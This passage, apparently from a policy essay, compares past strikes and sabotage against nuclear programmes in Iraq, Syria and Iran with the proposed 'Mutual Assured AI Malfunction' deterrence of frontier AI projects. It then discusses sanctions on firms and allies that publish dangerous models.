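Syria reacted differently when Israel destroyed a building at al-Kibar, in the Syrian desert, in September 2007. American officials said the building was a reactor, built with North Korean help and nearly ready to run, and the IAEA later judged that it very probably was one. Syria denied it and, as far as anyone knows, never tried to build another. Civil war began there less than four years later, so the raid may not be the only reason.

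*Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Belfer Center policy brief by Braut-Hegghammer, suggests why the Syrian and Iraqi cases differ. A state at an early stage may decide that rebuilding is too expensive, and may struggle to find another supplier. A state partway to making its own fissile material may give up or try harder, since an attack raises the cost of a bomb but also gives the government a reason to want one. A state that has mastered the whole process can rebuild quickly, and an attack may convince a divided leadership that it needs a bomb. Syria had bought a reactor that it probably could not have replaced by itself, while Iraq had oil money, thousands of engineers and many foreign suppliers.

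### The wider record of attacks

Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011), in *Attacking the Atom*, studied 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007, many of them during wars. They found that peacetime raids only modestly delayed the target's programme. Wartime attacks were less effective because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were. In 1991, for example, the coalition bombed Iraq for weeks without knowing about much of its nuclear programme.

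They also found that the raids that delayed a programme came well before the threat was imminent, when the attacker's case under international law was weakest. But a government that waits for clear proof of cheating may find that the target has already spread its equipment among several sites, or buried it.

Both peacetime targets had concentrated their important work in one place. Both also depended on foreign suppliers, and France refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme after Osirak. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, pointed out that Iran had several sites, some possibly secret, and enough skilled people to rebuild. They also thought an attack was less likely than the press suggested, because Israel had already fought wars against Iraq and Syria but not against Iran. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, after the two countries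 had exchanged direct fire for the first time in 2024, which fits the pattern they described.

Sabotage can delay a nuclear program without a bombing raid. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, infected the control systems of Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. It changed the speed of the centrifuges until some broke, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Iran removed about 1,000 of its nearly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, but it replaced them within months and made more enriched uranium in 2010 than in 2009. The worm also spread to computers around the world, where anyone could study it.

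Later sabotage may have hardened Iran's position. In 2020 an explosion wrecked a centrifuge workshop at Natanz, and Iran said it would build a replacement inside a nearby mountain. In April 2021 another act of sabotage cut the plant's power, and within days Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 per cent for the first time.

### The strikes on Iran

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later, attacking Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. President Trump said the strikes had obliterated the programme. In an early report, the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that they had set it back only a few months (Price, Jalonick and colleagues, Associated Press, 2025).

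American estimates then rose somewhat. Slattery, Landay and Banco reported for Reuters in May 2026 that, before the strikes, US intelligence agencies had thought Iran could make the material and build a bomb in three to six months. Afterwards they put it at nine months to a year, so the strikes added about six months. These figures are longer than breakout time because they cover the time from a decision to build a bomb, which the agencies did not think Iran had made, to a finished weapon. US intelligence and the IAEA say Iran stopped its work on a warhead in 2003, though Israel and some experts believe it secretly kept parts of the effort going.

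Two months after it began on 28 February 2026, the war had not changed the estimate. American attacks concentrated on conventional forces, and few nuclear targets within reach of bombs remained. Eric Brewer, who once led American assessments of the programme, said that Iran's uranium was probably too deep underground for American bombs. Officials considered a ground raid to seize the uranium in the tunnels at Isfahan.

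The estimate could be too short. Israel has killed many of Iran's leading nuclear scientists, and Albright, the former inspector, told the reporters that "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed." The strikes may be the first large test of the argument about tacit knowledge. Iran's weaker air defences would also make a rush for a bomb more dangerous for it. But the estimate may also be out of date, since Iran has had months to work in places nobody is watching.

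The loss of inspections offsets much of the gain. When inspectors could measure the stockpile every month, they would probably have noticed a diversion with two to five months to spare. Governments now have nine to twelve months after Iran decides to build a weapon, but they might not learn of the decision for most of that time. In November the United States, Britain, France and Germany jointly accused Iran of stonewalling the agency (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*).

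The war has also shown the harm that enforcement can cause. Iran choked traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which carried about a fifth of the world's oil. By late August, the United States was turning from bombing to economic pressure, Iran was still refusing to yield, and the war was depleting American weapons stocks and political support (Ben Ari, *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted*, 2026). Trump was still threatening to strike Pickaxe Mountain, an underground site near Natanz. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) suggested that the argument inside Iran for building a weapon might be getting stronger.

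Iran remains in the NPT, but its politicians now openly discuss leaving. In September lawmakers submitted a withdrawal bill to parliament's presiding board, according to the state broadcaster in Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). On 23 November Ebrahim Azizi, the head of parliament's national security committee, said parliament could pass such a law quickly once the country's leadership decided to, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026). These moves are weaker evidence of a decision to leave than they seem, because lawmakers had talked of leaving before the war and the threat is useful in bargaining. Leaving would end Iran's legal duty to admit inspectors, and the enforcers would have even less information.

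### Threatening AI projects

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes similar enforcement for AI, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang modelled the name on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed. They expect that a state about to build AI far beyond its rivals' would frighten those rivals, whether or not it could keep the system under control, and that they would disable the project before it succeeded. Knowing this, every government would hold back.

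*Superintelligence Strategy* sets out an escalating series of attacks, starting with spying on a developer's messages. Next comes covert sabotage, for which it gives Stuxnet as an example. Insiders or hackers could corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often. After that come open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then missiles, and finally attacks on targets that have nothing to do with AI. The paper argues that nobody can protect a large data centre against these attacks. Burying one would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and push the cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars.

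To keep the threat from causing a war, the proposal also calls for rivals to agree in advance which attack would follow which provocation, build data centres far from cities, and accept inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services.

Frontier training is a reasonable target for such threats, because a run usually lasts months and other governments can find the building where it takes place. Sabotage that slightly degrades a run might even go unnoticed, because developers cannot predict exactly how a run will turn out.

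The comparison with mutual assured destruction is weak, though. Unlike nuclear deterrence, MAIM threatens a state that is building something rather than one that attacks, so whoever carries out the threat has to strike first, in peacetime. The closest precedents are the strikes on Osirak and al-Kibar, but neither Iraq nor Syria could hit back hard, whereas China and the United States both can. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, as *Superintelligence Strategy* itself mentions, but did not do it.

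Fuhrmann and Kreps still offer some support for taking the threat seriously. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, they found that states' decisions to attack nuclear programmes depended on how dangerous they thought the other side would be with a bomb, and that fear of retaliation or censure did not deter them. A government convinced that a rival's AI would leave it defenceless might therefore accept enormous risks.

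Scholars disagree about whether anyone should be so convinced. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI would not free a state from the danger of nuclear retaliation. If he is right, a lead in AI is less decisive than MAIM assumes, and a rival has less reason to bomb a data centre. Karl Mueller replies, in effect, that leaders will act on what they believe. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is before such AI arrives, when governments are guessing about each other's progress.

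MAIM has no equivalent of breakout time that a government could use to judge when to act. Nuclear analysts can calculate how far a stock of uranium is from a bomb, but nobody can say how many months of training separate a strong model from one that would give its owner dominance. In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that military and civilian AI often work identically, so telling them apart would mean intruding on a state's military and economic secrets. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the threat of attack gives rivals leverage to demand inspections, but Iran responded to actual attacks by shutting inspectors out.

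The delay might also be short. Developers save copies of a model during training, so after a crash they can restart from the last good copy. Destroying the chips would hurt more, but the world is adding them very quickly. If a country's stock grows 3.3 times a year, the recent world rate, and an attack destroys a share *d* of it, the country is back to its old total after *t* years, where

3.3ᵗ = 1 + *d*

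*t* is about four months if it loses half its chips and about seven if it loses all of them. This assumes that new chips arrive on schedule and that there are buildings and power for them, so the true figures would be higher, particularly for China, which cannot freely buy the best chips. The effects of an attack on chip factories would last much longer, but most of the factories are in Taiwan and supply both sides.

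### What remains to attack after release

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not expect MAIM to restrain terrorists, whom they consider too unpredictable to deter. Enforcement gets weaker at each step along the AI production chain, and an attacker gets unrestricted AI at the end of it.

| Step | Typical time | What a government could still stop |
|---|---|---|
| Building a large data centre | A year or more | Chips, construction, power supply |
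| Training a frontier model | Weeks or months | The run, the data centre, the staff |
| Testing before release | Days or months | The developer's decision to publish |
| Copying the weights | Hours | The first copy, if someone notices |
| Use by an attacker | Any time afterwards | Individual attackers, once found |

Bombing Iran at least destroyed centrifuges that it has to rebuild, but destroying a developer's servers after it releases a model's weights would leave every other copy working. Some of the sabotage in MAIM could even spread a model, because its escalation ladder includes stealing weights.

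So an enforcer concerned with misuse would have to act before release, and would need police and courts more than aircraft. Companies own most frontier models, and a company's own government can order it not to publish, under threat of prison or closure. This works faster than any air strike, but only if the government is willing. Otherwise, other governments have to put pressure on that state, as they did with North Korea.

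### Whether anyone would punish firms or allies

Governments have punished foreign companies, including those from allied countries, for selling dangerous technology. In the 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese firm, sold the Soviet Union machine tools that helped make quieter submarine propellers. In 1988 the US Congress banned Toshiba Machine's products from the American market for three years and barred federal agencies from making most purchases from its parent company.

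The penalty can be severe when the company depends on the country imposing it. In April 2018 the United States barred American firms from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment that had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks. President Trump then intervened, and the ban ended in July after ZTE paid a $1 billion fine. As with aid to Pakistan, the United States put other goals ahead of enforcement.

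The United States has already put such pressure on an AI developer. In January 2025 it added the Chinese company Zhipu to its trade blacklist, saying that Zhipu's research helped China's military. Zhipu later published GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that CAISI rated highly for cyberattacks. Losing access to American technology therefore did not stop the company from making a strong model. But the listing was not a punishment for publishing weights, so it does not show that such a punishment would fail.

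If Miller's argument applies to companies, penalties would work best when they were written into law before a developer trained a dangerous model, and when the developer had a lot to lose. Many Chinese developers want foreign customers and American chips, so some would probably take a credible threat seriously. But a government would struggle to make the threat credible while its own companies were free to do the same thing, and in 2026 the US government decided not to ban open weights at home.

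Allies would be even harder to pressure. The United States could more easily justify its pressure on South Korea because almost everyone agreed that a new nuclear state would be bad, but there is no such agreement about publishing a strong AI model. France, for example, would probably treat American sanctions on Mistral as an attack on its industry, and might respond by giving the company more money.

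Vaynman and Volpe's alternative relies on the companies' own interests. They suggest that leading states and firms form a cartel with common standards, such as verifiable watermarks or separate hardware, that make military AI recognisable. Members could win government contracts, and firms that refused to join could lose access to valuable markets. Governments routinely impose penalties of this sort, so the threat is more credible than that of a missile strike. But the cartel was designed to distinguish military systems from civilian ones, and a company that gives its model away may care less about losing access to a market than one that sells it.
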